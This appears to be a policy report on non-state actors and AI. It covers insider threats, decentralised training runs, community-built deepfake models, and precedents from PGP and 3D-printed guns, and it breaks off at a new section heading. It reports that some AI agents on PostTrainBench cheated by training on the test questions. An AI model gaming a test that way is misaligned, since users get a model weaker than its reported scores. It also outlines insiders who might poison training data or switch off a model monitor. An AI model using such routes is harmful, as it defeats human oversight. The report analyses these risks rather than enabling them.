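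Federal prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to capture confidential discussions of the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. The published charge doesn't establish a motive, which could as easily be money as ideology, so the case shouldn't be counted as ideological.

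Companies can use many of the same protections against employees who steal for money and those who act for a cause. If no single employee can copy a model's weights, an employee's motive matters little. Other measures work against only one motive. Checking for unexplained income will not find someone like Klaus Fuchs, who acted out of belief. A trusted way to raise safety concerns might satisfy a worried researcher but would not deter someone stealing for money.

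### Whether threat models built around misuse can represent these people

The attack on Altman's home fits a general threat model, with an actor, a crude weapon, a few steps and a victim. Company frameworks, however, start from what an AI model can do, and the accused man's alleged plan did not require a model's help. Such attacks could therefore become common without changing any capability threshold.

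Most anti-AI violence probably belongs outside AI safety frameworks. Police and corporate security staff already deal with threats to executives, and evaluating a language model would not help them. A company that listed "anti-AI extremists" as a threat would also be classifying its own critics, with a financial interest in classifying them broadly. If it must name something, it can name conduct, such as threats and arson, which PauseAI and the residents of Indianapolis have no part in.

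Insiders, by contrast, could do harm through the model itself. An insider who believes that AI should belong to everyone might publish the weights, while one who believes that AI should not exist might corrupt the training data or switch off a system that monitors the model. RAND's tiers describe the ability to steal a model, so they cover the first case much better than the second. A framework based on what each insider could do with an ordinary employee's access would cover both, without anyone having to ask employees what they believe.

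The categories can also overlap. An opponent of AI who asks a chatbot for help with an attack is misusing it in the ordinary sense, and the safeguards against violent requests apply to that person as to anyone else.

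## Online communities as developers and distributors of AI models

Nearly all the attackers and propagandists known to have used AI relied on tools that companies had built. Online communities, by contrast, can easily adapt models themselves, and a few groups have trained new ones, but nobody outside a company has trained a model that competes with the current leading models.

### Who paid for the early volunteer projects

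EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a Discord chat server where Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, a model that OpenAI let outsiders use only through its own service. Anyone could join the server and pick up a task. By February 2022 the volunteers had published the Pile, a large collection of training text, and GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters. Google donated time on its chips for the early models, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided the chips for the largest. In 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit institute with paid researchers. Its donors included the image-generator company Stability AI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

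Hugging Face organised BigScience as a research workshop lasting about a year, and more than 1,000 researchers took part, mostly as volunteers. In 2022, before the workshop ended, they published BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, trained on text in 46 human languages. They trained it on Jean Zay, a publicly owned French supercomputer, using a grant of computing time worth about €3 million.

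LAION is a registered non-profit association that Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher, started with people he met online. It is better known for datasets than for models. In 2022 it published LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned images. Stability AI, which had helped pay for LAION's computing, worked with academic partners to train the image generator Stable Diffusion on part of the list.

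The volunteers in these projects supplied skill and a great deal of labour, but a company or a government supplied the chips and could have stopped the work if it had lost interest.

### Training a model over the internet

Some developers have tried to train models without a sponsor by pooling chips over the internet. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this "decentralised" training because a community provides the chips and no central body coordinates the work. They reserve "distributed" for a company training across several of its own data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

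In an early example from 2021, volunteers trained a small Bengali language model on their own computers. According to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), they finished in 22 days, while a standard server with eight data-centre chips would have needed more than three months. The organisers let only people on an approved list take part and assumed the results those people sent were correct.

Slow communication between computers is the main obstacle to training a model over the internet. Chips that train a model together normally exchange results after every step, which is quick inside a data centre. Epoch AI calculated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that using the same method over home connections to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years.

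Newer methods avoid this by letting copies of the model train separately for a while. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the largest run of this kind, which worked roughly as follows:

1. Every participant starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each participant trains that copy on a different share of the text for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, without contacting the others.
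3. Each participant's software compares the new weights with the old ones. The difference is the update that this copy has to offer.
4. The software compresses the update. Out of every 4,096 numbers it keeps the 64 largest and rounds each to 2 bits. It saves most of what it left out and adds that to the next update.
5. Participants upload their updates. A checking program tests some of them by measuring whether they make the model better at predicting text, and selects up to 20.
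6. Everyone downloads the selected updates, averages them and applies the average, so all the copies match again.

The compression does most of the work. Uncompressed, 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each take up 131,072 bits. The 64 surviving numbers need 2 bits each, plus 12 bits to record where each one belongs:

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits,

which is about 146 times smaller. For a model with 72 billion parameters, each upload shrinks from about 290 gigabytes to 2. Lidin and colleagues report that synchronising took about 70 seconds a round, so the chips spent roughly 94 percent of their time on training.

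Synchronising the copies of a model only rarely makes training less efficient, because the copies drift apart. Epoch AI cites tests in which going from one copy to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training computation. Extrapolating from those tests, it estimates that training with 10,000 copies would take about six times as much computation as training in a data centre to reach the same quality.

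Every participant in Covenant's method has to hold the whole model, which rules out home computers. Pluralis Research, a start-up, instead cuts the model into seven consecutive slices and gives each participant one, so text passes from machine to machine. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report using this method to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, in 40 days. The public contributed 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run, which would have repeatedly crashed an ordinary training run. For the same computing power, the run processed 63 percent as much text as a data centre would have.

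### What Covenant-72B achieved

Covenant AI, another start-up, announced its model in March 2026. Anyone with suitable chips could help train it without asking permission. At least 70 participants did, with an average of about 17 contributing to each round. They trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The table compares the model with INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet-trained model whose organisers chose the participants, and with two models trained in ordinary data centres. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

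| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where training took place | Internet | Internet | Data centre | Data centre |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 32.7 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.8 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
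| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 70.3 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |

When it appeared, Covenant-72B was the best model whose training was open to anyone. It is about as good as Llama 2, which Meta had released more than two and a half years earlier, in July 2023, and its developers used little more than half as much text. Kryś and colleagues estimate that start-ups in this field had raised about $145 million by 2025. At least one of them hoped to match OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year, but Covenant-72B is far less capable than o3.

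The run was open to anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. In *Orion-100B*, Steffen Cruz estimates that renting those chips costs about $50 an hour and concludes that almost nobody can afford to join. Cruz works on a rival system at the company Macrocosmos, but the arithmetic supports his conclusion. Each round covered about 200 million tokens, so the run needed about 5,500 rounds of 21 minutes each, or 80 days. Seventeen participants paying $50 an hour for 80 days would have spent about $1.6 million in total.

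The Covenant training run used Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network that rewards participants for useful updates, so Covenant's participants had more in common with contractors than with EleutherAI's volunteers. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), the Covenant team left the network soon afterwards, following a governance crisis. Those who remained planned to train a trillion-parameter model, timing the run to coincide with American regulators' review of an investment fund that would hold Bittensor's currency.

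The run also relied on Cloudflare, an American company that provided the online storage participants used to exchange updates and could presumably have cut them off. Pluralis runs the program that admits machines to its own network. Kryś and colleagues worry that nobody could switch off a dangerous model in a fully decentralised system. They found that nobody had yet built one, though some developers want to.

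### The gap in computing power

The usual rule of thumb gives Covenant-72B's training computation as

6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 1,000 times as many as Covenant. According to *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026), Covenant's participants used perhaps 160 chips at a time, while leading companies train on tens or hundreds of thousands. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of those companies, but he takes Covenant's training technique seriously and thinks models trained this way might one day be common on personal devices.

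According to Epoch AI, the largest training runs conducted over the internet grew about 20-fold a year between 2020 and the end of 2025, while the largest runs overall grew about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year, and a 1,000-fold gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, presumably because it starts from a slightly larger gap.

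Epoch AI doubts that the faster trend can last, because the extra chips have to come from somewhere. One guide is Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins for medical research. It peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A network of that size running for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would perform

(2.43 × 10¹⁸) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A 100-day training run at Folding@home's peak speed would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 44 times Covenant's total and twice the threshold in the EU's AI Act, but only one twenty-fourth of Grok 4's total. The estimate is generous. Folding@home reached its peak early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when a great many people wanted to help, and Kryś and colleagues warn that protein simulation is a different kind of computation from AI training. Chips in AI training also typically achieve only 30 or 40 percent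 of their peak speed. At 30 percent, the run would total about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Bitcoin is a more optimistic guide to how large training runs over the internet could become, because people will buy equipment for profit that they would not donate. Epoch AI values the Bitcoin network's equipment and buildings at about $30 billion, enough to buy AI chips that could complete a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From the two examples, it estimates that the largest internet training runs could use 50 to 5,000 times more computation than at the end of 2025, and that the current growth might last three to six years.

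The period would be shorter by Epoch AI's own numbers. At 20-fold growth a year, a 50-fold increase takes about 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase just under three years. By then, companies growing fivefold a year would reach about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 15 times what the Bitcoin-sized network could provide. This strengthens its conclusion that internet training is unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

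### Runs since Covenant-72B

Growth in training computation already seems to have slowed. Another 20-fold increase would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026, but known projects since March have used less than Covenant-72B did.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP |
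| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but Macrocosmos trained it for only about two days before stopping to save money. Macrocosmos rented all 48 chips itself, for perhaps $3,000 in total at the prices Cruz quotes. At the run's speed, matching Covenant's 1.1 trillion tokens would have taken almost four years. The experiment showed that the method works at that size and that single chips costing $1.25 an hour are enough to take part. Victor reported in *Bittensor This Week* that, in another demonstration, a developer trained a model with 176 billion parameters across four machines connected by the internet.

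The people who stayed on Covenant's old network instead held a 70-day competition in the summer of 2026, which Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes. Anyone could take the current best model, train it further by any method, and submit the result. A submission replaced the current best model if it predicted text reliably better, which happened 203 times in 2,163 contests. The final model has only 8.6 billion parameters, but it averaged 62 percent across 11 tests, compared with 58 percent for Covenant-72B.

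That is a good result for so small a model, but nobody has documented which 12 datasets the organisers used to evaluate it, or checked whether the training data included the test questions. The organisers also don't describe any safety training. A company that released a model this way would attract criticism, but hardly anyone has noticed this one, which had 181 downloads in a month according to its page.

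Computing power explains only part of the gap between these projects and leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. That is about 12 times Covenant's total, and close to what a network like Folding@home might achieve in practice in 100 days. But Kimi K2.5 is much better than Covenant-72B. Moonshot also has full-time engineers, carefully chosen data and extensive further training after the main run, all of which a volunteer network would still need even with 12 times more chips.

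### Adapting models that companies publish

Communities can avoid nearly all of this computation by fine-tuning a model that someone else has trained. The diocese that fine-tuned a model on its catechism needed roughly 1/260,000 of the computation that Covenant's participants used.

Online communities also need less expertise to develop models than they did. Clark describes PostTrainBench, a test in which an AI agent has ten hours on one H100 chip to improve a small model at a skill it hasn't been trained for. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5 to 23.2 percent. Human teams reached 51.1 percent. A model from September 2025 had managed 9.9 percent, and today's models are well ahead of Opus 4.6, so the remaining gap may not last long. However, some agents cheated by training on the test questions, so a user who can't check an agent's work might end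 up with a model that performs much worse than it did on the test.

The open-weight models that online communities build on keep improving. By Epoch AI's measure, they trail the frontier by four months, or 8 points on its index of overall capability, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the capability of frontier models within a year. If that still holds, a hobbyist's home computer can now run a model about as good as the best ones of late 2025.

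Open models lag further behind closed ones in cyberattack skills, by four to seven months depending on who measures it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, performed like Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks and like Opus 4.5 from the previous November on long ones. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, its American counterpart, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyberattack at its release, but considered it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

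The two assessments are compatible because models can improve a great deal in a few months. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. But a model that trails by six months may still be able to do damage. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could work out attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each, which many small groups could afford.

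### Deepfake and abuse models

People already make harmful models and share them in large numbers. For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins of the Oxford Internet Institute searched model descriptions on two public sites, Hugging Face and Civitai. He found almost 35,000 image generators adapted to depict a particular person, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded these models nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the subjects of 96 percent of the models, and the people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many of the descriptions signalled that the models were meant for making sexual images without the person's consent.

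The models averaged about 430 downloads each. Downloads don't count the images people made, and some of the models may have been harmless parodies, so the figures don't measure how many women these models harmed or how badly. They do show that a few suppliers can equip many more users. Like the abuse by 764's members, this harm falls far below the thresholds in company frameworks.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds images of child sexual abuse and gets them removed, has the best figures on AI-generated abuse material. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos that IWF analysts assessed in 2025, and also draws on what offenders wrote in their own dark-web communities. According to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), the analysts found 3,440 AI-generated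 videos that year, up from 13 in 2024. They placed 2,230 of those videos in the most extreme category under British law.

In October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025, 6,310 compared with 4,512 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Girls appeared in 98 percent of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender. A British service that helps children remove images received 420 reports this year of sexual images that children believed someone had faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to InternetUA's summary of a Guardian report.

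The number of still images has risen less steadily than these comparisons suggest. The total for images and videos rose by only 14 percent in 2025, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), although there were over 3,400 more videos. If the counts are comparable, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third before rising again in 2026. The IWF counts what its analysts find and assess, so part of any change reflects where they looked, but the increase in video is so large that changes in searching are unlikely to explain all of it. The figures also don't identify which models people used, so they don't show what share came from models that other community members had adapted.

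Governments and websites have responded mainly by restricting the supply of models. Britain has banned adapting or distributing AI models for making child abuse images, and anyone who develops one faces up to five years in prison. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. In a poll for the IWF, 82 percent of British adults wanted the government to ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design.

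Civitai and Hugging Face are companies, so they can be pressured to remove models. A community that shares models through a commercial site depends on the site's rules, its bank and the courts of the country where it operates. Removing a model makes it harder to find and probably deters casual users, but it doesn't affect copies that people have already saved. Determined offenders can also move to private forums, where there is no company to pressure.

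### What open communities contribute

Much ordinary AI research depends on open communities. Lidin and colleagues scored Covenant-72B with testing software written by EleutherAI's volunteers, which many companies also use. Kryś and colleagues write that decentralised training could let hospitals or individuals contribute to a model without sharing their private data. They also hope that collectively owned models might counter the concentration of power in a few firms, the danger that worries Davidson.

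Online communities also build models in languages that companies neglect. BLOOM's developers trained it on languages such as Yoruba and Kannada, for which there was little commercial demand, and volunteers built a Bengali model in 2021 because they wanted one in their own language. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, does similar work.

Publishing training data lets outsiders check it for mistakes, but it can't remove those mistakes from copies already downloaded. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 links to images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. He could do this because LAION had published the dataset, whereas few outsiders can search companies' private training data. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024. By then people had downloaded the original and trained image generators on it.

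People disagree more about whether open models help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the breach that led OpenAI to start rewriting its safety framework, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face CEO Clem Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Papadatos seems right about hospitals, but the argument is much weaker for an organisation like Hugging Face, which has skilled engineers and needed a model it could use immediately.

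Most of these benefits don't require the most capable models. A language project or a medical researcher can do a lot with a model that is a year old. Deepfake makers don't need a leading model either, so withholding only the most capable ones would preserve most of the benefits but prevent few of the harms to individuals. Withholding them would matter more for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where people worry mainly about the newest models.

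### Dependence on companies

The most popular community models are still built on models that companies released. The deepfake models that Hawkins counted were versions of Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI, and Flux, from Black Forest Labs. The leading open-weight language models on Epoch AI's list also come from companies, mostly Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. A few executives therefore largely decide which models communities can build on.

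If those companies stopped publishing weights, communities would soon fall behind. Kryś and colleagues think training over the internet would then matter more, as the remaining way to produce a new open model, though present evidence suggests it would be slow. Existing models would stay in circulation, but some would become less useful to attackers sooner than others. A 2026 model should become less useful for cyberattacks as software companies fix the security holes it can find, while a deepfake made with an old image generator could hurt its victim as much in 2030 as today.

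## Encryption and 3D-printed firearms as technologies spread by online communities

Volunteers were spreading technologies that governments wanted to control before anyone published the weights of an AI model. PGP, an encryption program released in 1991, and the Liberator, a 3D-printable gun released in 2013, are useful precedents because enough time has passed to see their effects. In both cases, American officials applied export law to files that people abroad already had.

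### PGP and the export rules

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s American law classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence. Philip Zimmermann, a software engineer and peace campaigner in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which brought strong encryption to ordinary personal computers. In June 1991 someone posted it to Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. Zimmermann always maintained that he had not put it on the internet himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). His lawyer told a reporter that he "gave it to friends" as a political statement, according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*.

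Volunteers in several countries helped Phil Zimmermann rewrite his encryption program, PGP, and US Customs began to investigate soon after version 2.0 came out in 1992. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason. In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2001) wrote that the investigation had helped make PGP popular. In 1997 his company published the code of a newer version as printed books, which the export rules didn't cover. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

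Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court. According to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, he sent the State Department an encryption program and papers explaining it in June 1992, while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and officials told him he needed a licence to publish. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. President Clinton moved the licensing of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department that December, but the judge struck down the new rules too.

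In May 1999 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit agreed, two to one, and called the rules a "prepublication licensing scheme". The judges did not protect all software, and stressed that some software is not expression, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999).

The court soon withdrew this opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the Commerce Department changed its rules. From January 2000, Americans could post open-source encryption code online after notifying the government, and companies could export most retail products after a single review. The government gave up most of its position without a final judgment against it.

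Zimmermann credits the controversy over PGP with helping to end the export limits on encryption. He is probably partly right, but he and Bernstein also had powerful allies in industry. American software companies were losing sales to foreign competitors, and online shops needed to protect card numbers. Without that support, volunteers might have waited much longer for the limits to end.

Commerce probably gained the most, since online banking and shopping depend on strong encryption. Privacy improved more slowly, and mostly through companies. Few people used PGP for email, but in 2016 WhatsApp gave about a billion users end-to-end encryption without requiring them to learn anything.

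Encryption has also helped criminals. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* lists encrypted messaging and secure email among the tools that extremists use to avoid detection. Police have sometimes found ways around encryption. In 2020, for example, French and Dutch investigators broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug traffickers, and read its users' messages.

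Nobody has a good estimate of how much crime encryption has made possible or prevented. The export rules also did unintended harm. Software makers had built weakened encryption for foreign customers, and in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted it, which let attackers break connections that looked secure.

### Printed guns and the groups that share them

Cody Wilson, a law student at the University of Texas, founded the non-profit Defense Distributed to publish designs for 3D-printed guns. In May 2013 it released the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days, according to *Printing Terror*, a 2024 study in the *CTC Sentinel*. Within days the State Department ordered Wilson to remove them under the same export regulations that had covered PGP. He complied, but copies were already on file-sharing sites.

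Wilson sued in 2015, arguing much as Bernstein had that the files were speech, but the courts refused to suspend the ban while the case continued. The Trump administration settled in 2018 by agreeing to let him publish, but a group of states sued and a judge in Seattle blocked the agreement. In 2020 the government moved control of most of these files to the Commerce Department, which requires a licence before anyone posts ready-to-print gun files on the open internet. An appeals court allowed the transfer in 2021. Unlike with encryption, the American government has kept its restrictions, though the files are still online.

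Other online groups have since done most of the design work. Their members are mainly hobbyists and gun-rights advocates in the United States, where making a gun for personal use is usually legal, but they also help people in countries where it is a crime. The most popular design came out in March 2020. Its creator, Jacob Duygu, wanted to defeat European gun laws. He said in a documentary that his network expelled extremists when they revealed themselves.

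Rajan Basra, a terrorism researcher, found reasons to doubt that this was enough. His *The Future is Now* (2022) describes Jim Holmgren, a Swedish white nationalist who used three usernames in the network's chat rooms and asked about both guns and explosives. Holmgren never mentioned his politics, and the moderators apparently suspected nothing. Basra later studied Duygu and found that he held racist and antisemitic beliefs and had endorsed right-wing terrorism, according to *The Growing Threat of 3D-Printed Firearms in Far Right Networks* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2025).

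### How much extremists have used printed guns

In a study for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), Basra found nine extremists or groups in Europe and Australia who had made or tried to make printed guns since 2019. Eight were on the far right, and the other was a republican paramilitary group in Northern Ireland. He suggested that far-right forums circulate more weapons manuals, and that people who expect a race war like to stockpile. He also concluded that printing was no shortcut, because it takes much time and effort and many people may give up.

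Several studies have since counted cases. *Printing Terror* covers right-wing extremists worldwide. Pauwels and Herbach (2024), in *Buy It, Steal It, Print It*, examined how European right-wing extremists get guns of any kind. Dass, in *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism* (2024), and Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues (2024), in *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms*, counted cases regardless of motive, most of which were criminal or had no known political motive.

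| Count | Period | Cases | What the cases involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basra | 2019 to April 2022 | 9 | 8 far-right, none jihadist |
| *Printing Terror* | 2017 to June 2024 | 35 | 22 attempts to make or acquire guns; 12 people with only the files |
| Pauwels and Herbach | 2019 to April 2024 | 118 | 17 involved printing, and 10 of those produced guns or parts |
| Dass | 2013 to March 2024 | 165 | 60 percent criminal, 15 percent linked to terrorism |
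| Schaufelbühl and colleagues | 2014 to August 2023 | 186 | 8 in which somebody fired a gun |

Right-wing cases in *Printing Terror* rose from four in 2020 to 11 in 2023, though some of the increase probably reflects greater police attention. Britain accounts for nine of the 35 cases, partly because its prosecutors use terrorism law against people who merely possess the files. Attacks are harder to miss than possession, and there have been very few. In Dass's 20 far-right cases, only one person fired a printed gun.

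That person was almost certainly the man who attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, in 2019. He killed two people with homemade guns, some with printed parts, but a locked door kept him out of the synagogue and his weapons repeatedly malfunctioned. Dass writes that the far right regards the attack as a success, while Basra reports that the far right considers it a failure, as the attacker did. Both found that later plotters had copies of his manifesto, so even a failed attack may inspire imitators.

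Jihadists are only starting to take an interest in 3D-printed weapons. *3D-Printed Warfare* (Elkind, 2026) describes two cases from autumn 2025. Belgian police found a printer at the home of a suspect in a drone plot, and American prosecutors charged a former National Guard member with trying to supply printed weapons to al-Qaeda. Elkind still expects printing to supplement knives and vehicles, which are easier to get. Europol counted 15 stabbings and five shootings among the 45 completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks that EU countries reported for 2025.

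Rebels in Myanmar have probably gained more from 3D-printed guns than any terrorist group has. GNET (2023) described the rebels' use of them as one of the first known cases on a battlefield. The rebels were fighting a war and had few other sources of weapons, while most European extremists could find simpler ones.

Governments are still adding controls. On December 4, 2026, EU governments agreed to seek rules that would criminalize owning, creating or sharing gun blueprints, with a maximum sentence of at least two years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tougher fight against firearms trafficking, targeting 3D-printed weapons* (2026). A New York law could require printer makers to install technology that blocks gun printing, but Lieb (2026), in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*, reports doubts about whether it can work.

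### Comparison with open-weight AI

The entries in the table are rough judgements.

| | Encryption software | Printed firearms | Open-weight AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Almost nothing | Almost nothing for the file, but each gun takes time and materials | Almost nothing |
| Skill needed | High to write, low to use | Considerable, though falling | Very high to train, moderate to fine-tune, low to use |
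| Physical inputs | An ordinary computer | A printer, other parts and ammunition | An ordinary computer for small models, several data-centre chips for the largest |
| Can governments control a few suppliers? | No, because the mathematics was public and firms in many countries sold products | Not for files, partly for equipment and ammunition | Largely for chips and new leading models, not for existing copies |
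| Can anyone recall a release? | No | No | No |
| Who gained | Online businesses, ordinary users, dissidents, criminals | Hobbyists, criminals, Myanmar's rebels, a few extremists | Researchers, small firms, speakers of neglected languages, fraudsters, makers of deepfakes |

Model weights resemble PGP most in how they spread. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model on a public forum about a week after the company offered it only to approved researchers. Meta could ask websites to remove the files but could not get back the copies people had saved.

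Running the largest models is another matter. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up

10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 5 × 10¹¹ bytes,

or 500 gigabytes. Someone with a 100-megabit connection could download it in about 11 hours. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the same person would need at least seven of them just to hold the model. Groups can rent that many chips quite cheaply, but then a cloud company has a record of the customer. Smaller models avoid this problem, and they keep improving.

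Printed guns are a better guide to physical attacks than encryption is. The Liberator's files were downloaded 100,000 times in two days but led to very little violence, largely because people still had to turn the files into a working weapon. The same should hold for AI models that people use to plan physical attacks. High download counts are more worrying for fraud, deepfakes and hacking, which can be carried out mostly with software.

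AI can also harm other people more directly than encryption can. A criminal who encrypts a message doesn't make anyone else's messages less safe, but one who uses a model to find security holes may cause others to lose money or data. Society adapted to the spread of PGP, but that doesn't mean it will adapt as well to a tool that is useful for attacks as well as defence.

### Technologies that did not spread

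This section includes encryption and 3D-printed firearms only because they spread, so they are good evidence of how volunteers spread controlled technologies, but not of how often they succeed. Controlled technologies that volunteers failed to spread would make a better comparison, but failures leave fewer records.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a technology that has not spread this way. More than 80 years after the first atomic bombs, nine states have them and no non-state group does. Secrecy is at most part of the reason. In 1979 the American government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, and gave up after another publication printed similar information. A government can lose control of the ideas and still prevent the weapons from spreading, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making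 either takes large industrial plants that inspectors and satellites have a reasonable chance of finding. Aum Shinrikyo's plan to mine its own uranium failed.

Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison with uranium therefore holds for training a leading AI model, since a data centre the size of Colossus 2 is also hard to hide. It does not hold for finished weights, which people can copy, so a single theft could end control over them.

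Governments that want to keep a capability from small groups have to act before a company publishes a model's weights or someone steals them. This is more feasible than it was with encryption, because one determined programmer could write encryption software, while volunteers have not yet trained a model that competes with the leading ones. But American rules would not be enough, because most of the best open models now come from China. Export controls on encryption had a similar weakness, since foreign firms were already selling strong encryption while American exporters waited for licences.

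## Diaspora networks and religious groups

PGP and the Liberator spread mainly among strangers, who trusted a file because other people on the same site had tried it. Emigrants and religious communities have older channels through relatives, pilgrims, shopkeepers and clergy. Writers on AI risk discuss these groups less than violent movements or software communities. On some questions there is no AI evidence, so how these groups used earlier technology matters more.

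### Cassette sermons before the Iranian Revolution

Ruhollah Khomeini, the cleric who led Iran's revolution in 1979, had lived in exile since 1964, mostly in the Iraqi city of Najaf. The shah's government ran Iranian television and censored the newspapers. Khomeini's followers taped his sermons, and travellers, many of them pilgrims, carried the cassettes into Iran. Sympathisers there copied them and passed them on through mosques and bazaars. In October 1978 he moved to a suburb of Paris, where aides read his statements over the telephone to people in Tehran, who recorded them for copying.

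*Small media, big revolution* (Sreberny and Mohammadi, 1994) traces how activists used cassettes and leaflets to spread the Iranian revolution. Sreberny and Mohammadi took part in the revolution, which gave them excellent access and perhaps some reason to rate its methods highly.

Copying a cassette took about as long as playing it, so one machine could make only a few copies a day. The sermons spread because many people were willing to copy them. If everyone who received a tape made two copies for friends the next day, one tape would become more than 2,000 within ten days. Listeners who got a tape through their mosque also had reason to think it was genuine, because they knew the person who had handed it to them.

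Cassettes didn't cause the Iranian revolution by themselves. Iran also had mass strikes, an ailing shah and a clergy that was already well organised. Egypt had no revolution in the same period, although Egyptians bought huge numbers of cassette sermons by the preacher Abdel Hamid Kishk.

AI would make parts of spreading a sermon much easier, since a preacher's followers can now translate it into dozens of languages in an afternoon. But it also lets anyone clone a voice cheaply. Khomeini's listeners could assume that a voice on tape was his, because an hour of speech was very hard to fake in 1978. A recording is now only about as credible as the person who passes it on, which may make personal networks more valuable, at least to people who still get their news through them.

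### The Tamil Tigers' supporters abroad

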